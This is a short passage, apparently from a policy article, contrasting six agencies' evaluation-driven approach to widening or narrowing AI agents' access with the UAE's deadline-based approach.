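The two sides also disagree about what should determine the pace. The six agencies want organisations to expand an agent's access when evaluations support it and reduce it after failures, so their approach has no end date. The UAE has set a deadline, and if the evaluations are disappointing, its officials will have to miss it or lower the standard.
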